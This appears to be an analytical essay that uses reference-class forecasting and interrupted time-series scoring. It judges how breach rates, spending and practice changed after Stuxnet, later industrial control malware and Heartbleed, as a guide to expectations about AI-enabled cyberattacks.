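# How security ecosystems absorbed past step changes in offensive capability, and what that implies for AI-enabled attacks

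## The question, the terms and how a past shock is scored

A step change in offensive capability is a sudden rise in what attackers can do to computer systems, or in how cheaply they can do it. The security ecosystem consists of the makers of software and hardware, the organizations that run their products, and the researchers and agencies that look for threats. It has been through several step changes since 2010, and each time experts warned that defenders would struggle to keep up.

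The current alarm is about AI. Google has reported finding an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped develop, the first such case it had found. The exploit worked against a flaw that nobody had yet fixed. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between the release of a fix and the first attacks.

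An insurer setting premiums, or anyone else who has to act on such warnings, needs to know how often new capabilities that alarmed security experts in the past led to lasting harm, or to lasting change of any kind.

### From flaw to breach

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files. It harms nobody by itself. An attacker first has to develop an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Running the exploit against a machine that has the flaw is an attack, which may fail. If the attack gives the attacker access to an organization's systems or data, the result is a breach.

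A patch is a change the maker issues to remove the vulnerability. It protects only the machines where someone has installed it. Attackers can still try the exploit on those machines, but the attempts won't lead to a breach.

It therefore matters a great deal whether attackers use a vulnerability before the maker has a fix (a zero-day) or after the fix is public (an n-day). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-day campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations. The attackers were breaking in by August 9, 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, so prompt patching could not have kept the first intruders out. Executives at the victim firms received extortion emails in late September. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

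The trouble with n-days is that organizations install patches slowly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on incident data from almost a hundred contributors, found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the most pressing vulnerabilities in 2025. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Machines that remain unpatched after the first wave of patching can keep an old exploit useful for years, though it becomes less valuable over time. Attackers have the most success in the first two years after a flaw becomes public, according to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

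Each disclosed vulnerability gets a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. CISA keeps a much shorter public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, which are the "most pressing" flaws in Verizon's figures. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in a real attack. Failed attacks count as evidence, even those against a decoy machine, but researchers' demonstrations do not. A flaw's presence in the catalog therefore does not show that it led to a breach.

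The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 15,074 new vulnerabilities in September 2026, more than three times the 4,537 recorded a year earlier (Heaton, 2026, *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead*). In the first nine months of 2026, CISA added only 249 entries to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. A large rise in newly found flaws is therefore weak evidence of a large rise in attacks, and weaker evidence still of a rise in breaches.

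In Verizon's latest data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. The rest began in other ways, including phishing and stolen passwords. If breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 31%. Verizon also defines "breach" more narrowly than most people do, as an incident with a confirmed disclosure of data. A program that wipes a company's disks without exposing any data doesn't count, however much it costs the company.

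### The outside view

Asking how earlier alarms turned out is a form of reference-class forecasting. The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. It distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on the first kind, even when they have little of it, and neglect the second. As a remedy, the report proposes an "external approach" that treats the problem as one of many, now better known as the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes overly optimistic forecasts to its counterpart, the "inside view".

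The set of similar cases is the reference class. The share of them in which a given outcome occurred is the base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky's own example is a publisher guessing the sales of a new book. Books in its category sell 4,000 copies on average, but the publisher's expert likes this one and expects 12,000. How far should the forecast move from the average towards the hunch? That depends on how good the expert's hunches are. Suppose that, shown pairs of manuscripts, the expert would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a score that runs from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for perfection: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast then covers 0.6 of the distance:

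4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

For an expert who did no better than chance, it would be 4,000, and the hunch would count for nothing. Someone with no track record in judging security alarms has little reason to claim a high score, so the history of past alarms ought to count for a good deal.

Kahneman and Tversky were modest about the procedure, which nobody had yet systematically evaluated. They also raised the objection that a forecast pulled towards the average will almost never predict something outside all past experience. They answered that a fallible forecaster who tries to predict exceptional cases will mostly raise false alarms, and that this is harmful in most situations. That seems right for a best single estimate, but it is less reassuring where a missed disaster does far more harm than a false alarm, as may be the case in security.

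The standard weakness of the method is that the answer depends on which class is chosen. The new book belongs with other books by its author, with books on its topic and with hardcover novels, and the averages of these classes will differ. A broad class offers plenty of data, but its books may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class fits better but may contain too few books to show the range of possible outcomes. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this difficulty affect every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

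More computing does not remove the reference class problem either. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual prediction. A forecast about AI-enabled attacks is an individual prediction, so the choice of reference class has to rest on argument, and a different choice may give a different number.

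### Five cases of different kinds

The class under examination here has five members:

- Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.
- Heartbleed, made public in 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory.
- EternalBlue was an exploit for Microsoft Windows that leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017 and went on to power two global outbreaks of malicious software.
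- Spectre, made public in 2018 alongside its sibling Meltdown, was a flaw in the design of most modern processors that let one program infer another's secrets.
- Automated fuzzing, which spread widely in the 2010s, finds flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

The five cases differ in kind. Stuxnet was a finished weapon built for one target, Heartbleed was a single flaw, Spectre was a family of closely related flaws, EternalBlue was a leaked exploit, and fuzzing is a general method of finding flaws. These differences affect how long each effect should last. Once makers patch a flaw, it becomes less useful to attackers as more systems receive the patch. No patch removes a method, so attackers and defenders can keep using it to find new flaws.

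### How a case earns its grades

Each case gets a grade on three outcomes. *Breach rates* are how often organizations suffer breaches, *spending* is how much they spend on security, and *practice* is what makers and defenders routinely do, such as how they test code or how fast they patch.

There are four possible grades. *None* means that the record is good enough to show a change and shows none. *Transient* means that the outcome departed from its earlier trend and returned to it within about three years. *Lasting* means that the departure was still visible five years after the event; one that lasts into the fourth year but is gone by the fifth counts as transient. *Cannot be measured* means that no comparable record exists from before and after. It will often be tempting to grade such cases as *none* instead. The KEV catalog, for example, dates only from 2021, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs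 Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes, so it provides no earlier record for comparison in any of the five cases.

Each change is also labeled *local* if it stayed within the affected product or sector, or *ecosystem-wide* if it reached organizations in general.

The comparison is always with the trend before the event, not just the level. This is the logic of the interrupted time series, a design that public health researchers use when they cannot run an experiment. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They fit the trend before the ban, extend it as if no ban had happened, and measure the gap between that line and the real figures. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower than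 expected.

An invented series shows why the trend matters. Suppose that breaches in some industry number 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 in five successive years, an average of 120. Then an alarming new exploit appears. Here are three possible sequels:

| Year after the event | Earlier trend, continued | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 175 | 190 |
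| 3 | 170 | 170 | 170 | 200 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 210 |
| 5 | 190 | 190 | 190 | 220 |
| Five-year average | 170 | 170 | 179 | 200 |

A before-and-after comparison shows a large rise in all three series, including a 42% rise in Series A, where the exploit had no effect and breaches kept growing by ten a year. Comparing each series with a continuation of its earlier trend instead gives a score of "none" for Series A, "transient" for Series B and "lasting" for Series C.

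The standard regression puts the same thing in one line:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂X + b₃TX

Y is the number of breaches, T is the number of years since the series began, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The coefficient b₁ is the earlier trend, here 10 breaches a year, b₂ is any sudden jump in level, and b₃ is any change in the rate of growth. In Series A, b₂ and b₃ are both zero. In Series C, b₂ is 30. Series B needs an extra term because its jump fades.

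The same mistake is easy to make with real security data. One common measure is the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation, which is negative when exploitation comes first. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Crediting AI with the whole 70-day fall since 2018 would get the timing badly wrong, because 64 days of it had occurred by 2024. The earlier decline averaged almost 11 days a year, so the 6-day drop in 2025 was, if anything, slower than the trend. A straight-line trend is a crude baseline for this measure, but a better one than the 2018 level.

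Trend comparison has its own weaknesses. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about simultaneous events and changes in how people record the data. Verizon's latest report covers more than 22,000 breaches, its largest number ever, but the number of cases it examines grows from year to year, so the larger count doesn't show that the rate of breaches rose. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding in advance what shape of effect to expect, because a researcher who picks the shape after seeing the figures will tend to find one. The Italian study had 59 monthly observations, while much security data comes once a year, so the grades will be rougher than anything in that study, and small effects may well go unseen.

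### Absorbed does not mean harmless

The ecosystem has absorbed a shock when the breach rate is back on its earlier trend. This definition covers only the long-run rate and leaves out the damage done before the rate recovers. In Series B the industry absorbs the exploit within three years but still suffers 45 extra breaches (30 in the first year and 15 in the second). Series C has 150 extra breaches over five years. If each of the 45 cost ten times as much as each of the 150, the absorbed shock would cost three times as much as the lasting one over those five years, and Series C would take fifteen years to reach the same total cost.

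Reserves, insurance and tested backups suit a one-time loss, while a changed rate justifies a permanently larger security budget. A forecaster who reads "transient" as "minor" will underestimate the preparation a one-time loss requires.

A breach rate that stays on trend also doesn't prove that the new capability was weak, because the rate depends on both attack and defense. If attackers became twice as effective and defenders doubled their effort, the rate might stay on trend, and the effect would appear in defenders' spending and practices instead.

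## Scoring Stuxnet: industrial control systems after 2010

An industrial control system is the equipment that runs a physical process, such as a power grid, a water plant or a production line. Sensors measure things like pressure and speed. Small, rugged computers called controllers read the sensors and adjust valves and motors accordingly. Operators follow the process on screens that display data from the controllers. An attacker who takes over the controllers can therefore damage machinery while the screens show normal operation.

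Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant had thousands of these machines, which spin uranium gas at 63,000 revolutions a minute and often broke even without sabotage. Langner (2013) analyzed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks. The first, in a version that someone uploaded to a malware-scanning site in 2007, closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors. Meanwhile, the program replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing unusual.

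The second attack, from 2009, was simpler and easier to notice. About once a month it took over the centrifuges' motors. One run drove the rotors to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. The next took 50 minutes to slow them almost to a standstill and speed them up again. While slowing down or speeding up, a rotor can break each time it passes through a speed at which it vibrates. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the centrifuges to wear out early and Iran's engineers to blame their own equipment.

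Contractors probably carried Stuxnet into the plant on laptops and USB sticks. They also carried it to their other clients, and it eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus firm, found it in 2010.

### The damage at Natanz

*Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, gives the best-known estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges. The institute, a US think tank that follows nuclear programs, also found that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed up. By its count, which the Iran Times quoted, another 1,000 centrifuges had broken in routine operation, so the sabotage roughly doubled the number lost. Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. In that case, with 9,000 installed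 and 2,000 broken, it could have built only 1,000 to 4,000 more, so each loss mattered more than the output figures suggest.

Estimates of the delay run from two years to nothing. Langner puts it at two years, and Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, at under three months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and argues that the attack may have helped Tehran on balance. Her reasons, given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, are that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while the rest of the world believed the program had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly.

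Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, another US think tank. That growth can't settle the argument by itself because, as Barzashka concedes, it might have been faster without Stuxnet. The low estimates still look more plausible. Langner's own estimate of two years is hard to reconcile with his count of the plant's equipment in the summer of 2010, when Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve.

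### The copycats

The wider alarm after Stuxnet hit Iran was about plants in other countries. Experts called the malware "unprecedented" and an "evolutionary leap", and many expected imitators to follow soon. Langner argued that although Stuxnet had been hard to build, anyone could now study its code to learn how to take over controllers and deceive operators. He considered civilian plants easier targets than Natanz because they buy standard equipment from a handful of vendors, so an engineer who knows one power station knows a good deal about the next. He expected somebody to eventually package the methods as point-and-click tools. He predicted that attacks would "almost definitely occur in the wake of Stuxnet" and that the attackers would not need a state's resources.

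He wrote this in 2013, after three years without the expected attacks, and admitted that he didn't know why America's adversaries had held back. Dunn Cavelty, a security scholar in Zurich, thought the public picture of cyber threats had been stable since the late 1990s and that Stuxnet had not changed it much.

Testing the forecast requires a rule for what counts as an imitator. In *Understanding ICS Malware*, Wylie (2025), who works for the US industrial security company Dragos, counts a program only if it works, can communicate with industrial equipment or its software, and was built to do harm there. This rule excludes ordinary ransomware that happens to hit a factory's Windows computers. It also excludes IOControl, a 2024 program that infected fuel-management devices but had no industrial functions of its own. Nine malware families had met the test by June 2025. Many of the dates and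 effects in this section come from Dark Reading's *A Brief History of ICS-Tailored Attacks* and a community list, *awesome ics malware*.

| Malware | Year found or used | What it did | Physical disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2010 | Damaged centrifuges at Natanz | Yes |
| Havex | 2013 | Gathered information from industrial networks | None known |
| BlackEnergy2 | 2014 | Targeted operators' control screens | None known |
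| Industroyer, or CrashOverride | 2016 | Cut power in Ukraine | Yes |
| Trisis, or Triton | 2017 | Shut down a Saudi oil and gas site several times | Yes |
| Industroyer2 | 2022 | Built to flip circuit breakers in Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Pipedream | 2022 | Built to control equipment from several makers | None known |
| Fuxnet | 2024 | Jammed links to gas, water and sewage sensors | Monitoring only |
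| FrostyGoop | 2024 | Cut heating in a Ukrainian city | Yes |

Eight malware families targeting industrial control systems appeared in the fifteen years after Stuxnet, about one every two years. Only three caused physical disruption, the first of them six years after Stuxnet's discovery. According to Dragos, FrostyGoop left about 100,000 customers without heating for two days in sub-zero weather.

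A looser rule changes the numbers slightly. The community list includes BlackEnergy3, which intruders used in the 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Counting it shortens the wait to five years and raises the number of disruptive successors to four. Two newer entries on the list are DynoWiper and ZionSiphon. DynoWiper was used in an attack on Poland's energy systems, but no power cut followed. ZionSiphon seems to have been aimed at industrial targets, but DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* (2026) describes a programming error that keeps it from activating. Under either rule, anyone who expected a wave of Stuxnet-like attacks within a few years of 2010 was wrong.

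### Why imitation was slow

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay disputed the popular view that cyberweapons are easy to use and favor the weak over the strong. He argued that Stuxnet supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because turning a flaw into a weapon that does a particular job inside a particular plant is complicated and uncertain, and the states best able to do it are already powerful.

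In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton compares what each side stands to gain from an operation, minus what it has to spend. She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost its makers, whom she identifies as the United States and Israel, far more than it cost Iran. The main expense was skilled labor, including hackers who found and exploited flaws and nuclear engineers who understood enrichment. Much of what the attackers needed to know was not on any computer, because engineers pass on by word of mouth the settings and habits that keep a plant running. The attackers therefore needed spies on the ground, which is expensive and dangerous.

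Langner's analysis supports much of this. He concluded that the makers must have tested Stuxnet on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have behaved differently. Copying the program would not have given an imitator the test plant or the intelligence. But he thought imitators could do without most of these resources, since they would pick easier targets and might not bother to hide. He guessed that concealment accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost.

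The record fits Slayton and Lindsay better on timing and Langner better on the form later attacks took. None of the eight later families is known to have secretly worn out machinery for months. FrostyGoop instead sent unauthorized commands over a standard industrial protocol. The Trisis intruders had tools for tampering with a plant's safety controllers, but the controllers malfunctioned and shut the site down, which many analysts read as an accident. If so, the intruders had run into the testing problem that Stuxnet's makers had paid to solve.

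Slayton warns against complacency because a high cost doesn't rule out an attack. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at far more than they spent fighting over it, and a determined government may well accept such a cost again.

The list is also short because attackers seldom need industrial malware. Jessica Lyons reported for The Register that generic malware and networks of hijacked computers do the job more easily. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes many of 2025's most disruptive incidents as attacks on login systems and on the servers that host operators' software. Plants could no longer monitor or control their processes, although nobody had touched a controller. Ransomware works in a similar way, and *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports an 11% rise in industrial cases that quarter. NotPetya,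 a 2017 outbreak that did not involve controllers, also halted factories. Counting only the nine families therefore understates the harm to industry, but the count is still a fair test of the forecast that others would copy Stuxnet.

### Access without disruption

One reply to Lindsay and Slayton is that states were learning all along and saw no reason to act yet. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that one group tracked by Dragos spent 2025 mapping control loops (the sensors, controllers and machines that keep a process steady) across US infrastructure. A second group breaks into internet-facing systems and, according to the SANS Institute, hands the access to others. Dragos (2026) links this second group to Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that US agencies attribute to China.

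Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) covers the most detailed recent case, that of an Iran-linked group that in 2023 was displaying slogans on operators' screens. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group then spent 18 months assembling servers loaded with legitimate engineering software for several makers' controllers. It then took project files from controllers at its targets, which included US water utilities, rewrote their control logic and faked the values that operators saw. It needed no zero-day, because the controllers were reachable from the open internet.

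This is close to the attack Langner had in mind, with standard equipment and many similar targets. But it came thirteen years after he wrote, and a group linked to a state carried it out.

Because of such cases, a forecaster can infer less from the quiet years. A government saving its access for a war barely shows up in peacetime figures, and two of the three disruptive successors to Stuxnet struck Ukraine, which has been in conflict with Russia since 2014. However, much of the evidence comes from companies that sell industrial security, which have to infer an intent to disrupt from access alone. It is also unclear how much Stuxnet influenced these groups. Langner counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programs by 2013, and some of them would presumably have turned to power and water systems without it.

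### The three grades

Breach rates get the grade *cannot be measured* because hardly anyone was looking for attacks on industrial systems before 2010. The Stuxnet sample uploaded in 2007 sat on a public scanning site for about six years before anyone identified it as malware, and other attacks from that period may have gone unnoticed. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, blocked malware on 19.17% of the industrial computers it monitors in the third quarter of 2026, according to IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026). Its figures for 2026 are below those of each of the previous four years, which is mildly reassuring about the present, but without a baseline from before 2010 they can't show whether anything changed that year.

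Eight copycat malware families appeared in fifteen years, several of them with one known victim, so they can't have added much to the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's latest report.

The effects of Stuxnet's Windows exploits are harder to bound. One exploit used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so just opening a folder on an infected USB stick could start the malware. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2010, but criminals adopted it and were still using it against unpatched machines more than five years later. This presumably led to some breaches, but nobody has counted them separately from others.

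Spending also gets *cannot be measured*, because there seems to be no consistent data on what plants spent on security before and after 2010. Langner saw the clearest surge of money in offense, where the US government invested heavily and set up its Cyber Command. But he gives no figure, the surge began before Stuxnet became public, and money for attacking other countries does not count as security spending here.

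The grade for practice is *lasting* and *local*, with moderate confidence. The clearest change is in how the makers of industrial equipment deal with flaws. Siemens made the controllers and engineering software that Stuxnet abused. By Langner's account, it at first disputed that its software had any vulnerabilities, and it took two years to patch one of them. By 2026 Siemens had a product security team that worked with Unit 42 on the CyberAv3ngers investigation. Disclosures of flaws in industrial products were rare before 2010 and rose quickly afterwards. Part of that rise reflects more people looking for flaws, which is itself a change in practice. Industrial security has since become a specialty with its own companies and training courses, and Dragos has published nine annual reports on the threat.

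Rules and standards are weaker evidence because work on both began before Stuxnet became public. In 2008, US regulators approved mandatory security rules for the power grid, drawn up by the industry body NERC. IEC 62443, the main international family of standards for industrial security, grew out of work that began in 2002. Stuxnet may have sped up the adoption of these rules and standards, but their creation was part of the earlier trend.

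Plants still patch slowly. In a 2024 survey of 150 organizations by TXOne Networks, another industrial security company, only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which cites the survey, adds that most sectors patch quarterly or less often. Nearly half of the respondents cited a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many cited worries about downtime, since installing a patch can mean stopping the process.

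Faster patching would have helped less than these figures suggest. Stuxnet attacked the controllers through legitimate product features, which Langner considers worse than bugs because a vendor can't quickly remove them. Pipedream also used legitimate features, twelve years after Stuxnet's discovery, as Robert Lee of Dragos explained in ASIS International's *No Longer a PIPEDREAM SEVENTH ICS Focused Malware Discovered*.

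## Scoring Heartbleed: patching the web and repairing OpenSSL

Websites whose addresses begin with "https" encrypt the traffic between visitor and server. In 2014 many of them used OpenSSL, a free software library, to do this. One of its lesser-used features, the heartbeat, let either side of a connection check that the other was still there. For example, the visitor's computer could send a short message and state its length, and the server would send the same message back.

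Heartbleed existed because OpenSSL did not check a heartbeat message's stated length against its actual length. An attacker could send a single byte and state a length of 65,535, the maximum for the two-byte field. The server would then send back about 64 kilobytes of its memory, starting with the byte it had just received. Attackers couldn't choose which part of memory they got, but they could repeat the request until they got something useful, such as a password or the private key behind the site's encryption. OpenSSL kept no record of heartbeats, so victims had no log of the attacks, according to *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues.

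Heartbleed shipped in a new version of OpenSSL in March 2012. A Google employee found it two years later, and Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently 12 days after that. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a patch on April 7, 2014. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, rated it 11 on a scale of 1 to 10.

The confirmed thefts were small by comparison. Canada's tax agency lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. Thieves took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the Bitcoin company BTCJam, which reimbursed them. In a much larger but unproven case, some researchers believe attackers used Heartbleed to steal 4.5 million health records, according to SecurityWeek's *Heartbleed Still Affects 200,000 Devices*.

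### Attackers before and after April 7

Two discoveries within two weeks, after two years without any, made it plausible that somebody else had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. To check, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues searched saved raw traffic from four networks, including one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for heartbeat exploits. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, they report finding none from before the announcement.

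The copies covered only a few months of 2012 and 2013 and a longer stretch just before the disclosure. They make it unlikely that anyone was scanning widely for vulnerable servers in those periods, but a spy agency using the flaw against a few chosen targets would have escaped notice.

The first attempt to exploit Heartbleed came less than 22 hours after the announcement. By the end of April, Durumeric and colleagues had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. Two-thirds came from a public service that let people test servers for the flaw, so the total overstates how many were hostile. Seven sources succeeded against 12 machines, not counting a decoy that was deliberately vulnerable.

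For most organizations Heartbleed was therefore an n-day, and the damage depended on how fast they patched.

### Two quick weeks and a long plateau

Durumeric and colleagues measured the patching with a harmless version of the attack. They sent each server a heartbeat request with no content and a stated length of zero. A patched server ignores it, while a vulnerable one answers with random padding but reveals nothing from its memory. They repeatedly tested the million most popular websites, as ranked by Alexa, along with a fresh random 1% of public internet addresses every eight hours. A bug in the scanner made it miss 6.5% to 10.5% of vulnerable machines, so the true vulnerability rates were slightly higher than the published ones.

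The scans began two days after the announcement, when many sites had already patched, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been exposed at the start. For an upper limit, they used the 60% of HTTPS sites in the top million that supported heartbeats. Of those, 91% ran server software known to be affected, which gives about 55%. For a lower limit, they used two encryption features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL as the heartbeat. About 32.6% of sites had at least one of these features, and 72.7% of those ran affected software, which gives about 24%.

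The biggest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48. About 11% of all HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable after two days. That share dropped quickly for roughly two weeks and then hardly changed. On June 4, almost two months after the announcement, it was 3.1%.

A few companies had a large effect on how quickly servers were patched. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained over half of the vulnerable servers. In late April, the share of the internet's HTTPS servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day, mostly because a few of these companies patched their machines.

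Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues looked up a contact address for each network that still had vulnerable machines, leaving out devices such as printers and cameras, which often had no patch available. They split the contacts at random into two groups and emailed them to prompt them to patch, the first group on April 28 and the second on May 7. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second, a relative increase of 47%. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

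The study used a generous measure, counting operators as having responded if they fixed even one machine on the list. Even so, random assignment makes this unusually good evidence about patching. Seventeen operators answered a survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed before the email. They usually said they had overlooked the vulnerable machines or didn't control them. More publicity would have done little for these operators, at least, but they learned something new from a list of their own vulnerable machines.

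Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, provides later counts of the unpatched remainder.

| Date | Still vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2014 | About 2 million | Durumeric and colleagues, from a 1% sample |
| April 24, 2014 | 588,686 | Durumeric and colleagues, from a full scan |
| November 2015 | 238,000 | Shodan, in SecurityWeek |
| Early 2017 | 199,594 | Shodan, in SecurityWeek |

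The two sources count differently, so comparisons between them are rough, but the number fell by about 70% in the first 15 days, by a further 60% in the next 19 months, and by only 16% in the 14 months after that. Devices such as firewalls and printers made up 56% of the April 24 total, which helps explain the slowdown. By the last count, more than 70,000 of the services had expired security certificates, which suggests that nobody was maintaining them. Many of those machines probably held little worth stealing, but an intruder can still use a forgotten machine to get into a network.

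### The keys that nobody changed

Installing the patch stopped the leak but did not protect secrets that had already leaked. The most valuable was a site's private key. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and browsers rely on it to tell the real site from a fake. Anyone who had copied the private key could still impersonate the site after it was patched. To be safe, operators had to obtain a new certificate with a new key and have the old certificate revoked, which puts it on a public list of certificates that browsers should reject.

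Zhang and colleagues identified 107,712 certificates in use on servers that had been vulnerable. Three weeks after the announcement, over 73% of them had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Where operators had replaced certificates because of Heartbleed, they had still not revoked 60% of the old ones, and about 4% of the new ones reused the old key, which made those replacements pointless. Some of the unrevoked certificates were not due to expire until 2020.

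Durumeric and colleagues found that, of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% patched within a month and only 10% replaced their certificates. They also found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had fixed a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, that had produced guessable keys, but replaced their certificates more slowly. The researchers suspect this was because the Debian keys were known to be bad, whereas a site vulnerable to Heartbleed might never have lost its key.

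The web's recovery from Heartbleed looks slower when measured by certificates than by patching, which was almost complete by June. However, nobody knows how many of the exposed keys attackers ever obtained.

### Repairing OpenSSL

OpenSSL was understaffed and poorly funded before Heartbleed. Ericson, in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, counts fewer than ten regular contributors and "1 1/2 maintainers" before April 2014. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, reports that the project had no full-time developers, almost 1,500 unresolved issues and about $2,000 a year in donations.

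Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on free software that the internet depended on. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies backed it. The initiative funded two full-time developers and a code audit for OpenSSL, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, OpenSSL had grown from two main developers to a team of fifteen. In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the initiative into a successor, the Open Source Security Foundation.

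Walden used regression discontinuity on monthly measures of the code to test whether all this changed the software. The method estimates the sudden jump and the change in trend at a cutoff, the month in which the change is supposed to have begun. The grades given here are based on the same kind of trend comparison.

For the code itself, Walden set the cutoff at February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed. He first chose it by eye, from graphs in which some measures drop abruptly that month. Choosing a date this way makes an effect easier to find, but the project's own records support the date. The developers had spent those ten months building a team, writing policies and planning, and in February they reformatted the entire code base.

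Some of the results follow almost automatically from that, such as formatting becoming far more consistent in the month when the developers reformatted everything. Code complexity, measured by the number of different paths through the code, is more informative. It had been rising slightly, but it fell by about 7% at the cutoff and then declined steadily. Project activity responded sooner, so Walden used April 2014 as the cutoff for it. Accepted changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and monthly contributors rose from 7 to 21.

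Most of the improvements were still in place at the end of 2019. The code kept getting less complex, new contributions needed approval from two reviewers, and the number of automated tests had grown from 42 to 152. The code shrank by about a tenth in 2015 but began growing again in 2016 as the developers added features.

Walden studied only OpenSSL and didn't compare it with a similar library, so some of the change may reflect better tools for open-source projects in general. But better tools don't easily explain the jump in activity right after April 2014 or the arrival of four paid developers.

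### Why more flaws can be good news

OpenSSL's published vulnerabilities rose from an average of 4 a year before Heartbleed to 30.3 a year from 2014 to 2016, then fell to 7.3 a year from 2017 to 2019. By that measure, OpenSSL seemed to get much worse after Heartbleed. These are raw counts, separate from the regression. The average had already risen to 7.0 a year in the last four years before Heartbleed, and the count returned to roughly that level within three years.

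Walden attributes the high count to people finally looking for flaws. Only 5 of the 91 flaws found in 2014–2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the new developers and outside researchers were mostly finding and fixing old mistakes. He concludes that a low count may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding flaws. The 5-in-91 figure is weaker support than it looks, because most of the code at that time was old anyway. But the timing and the drop in the flaws' average severity both fit his account.

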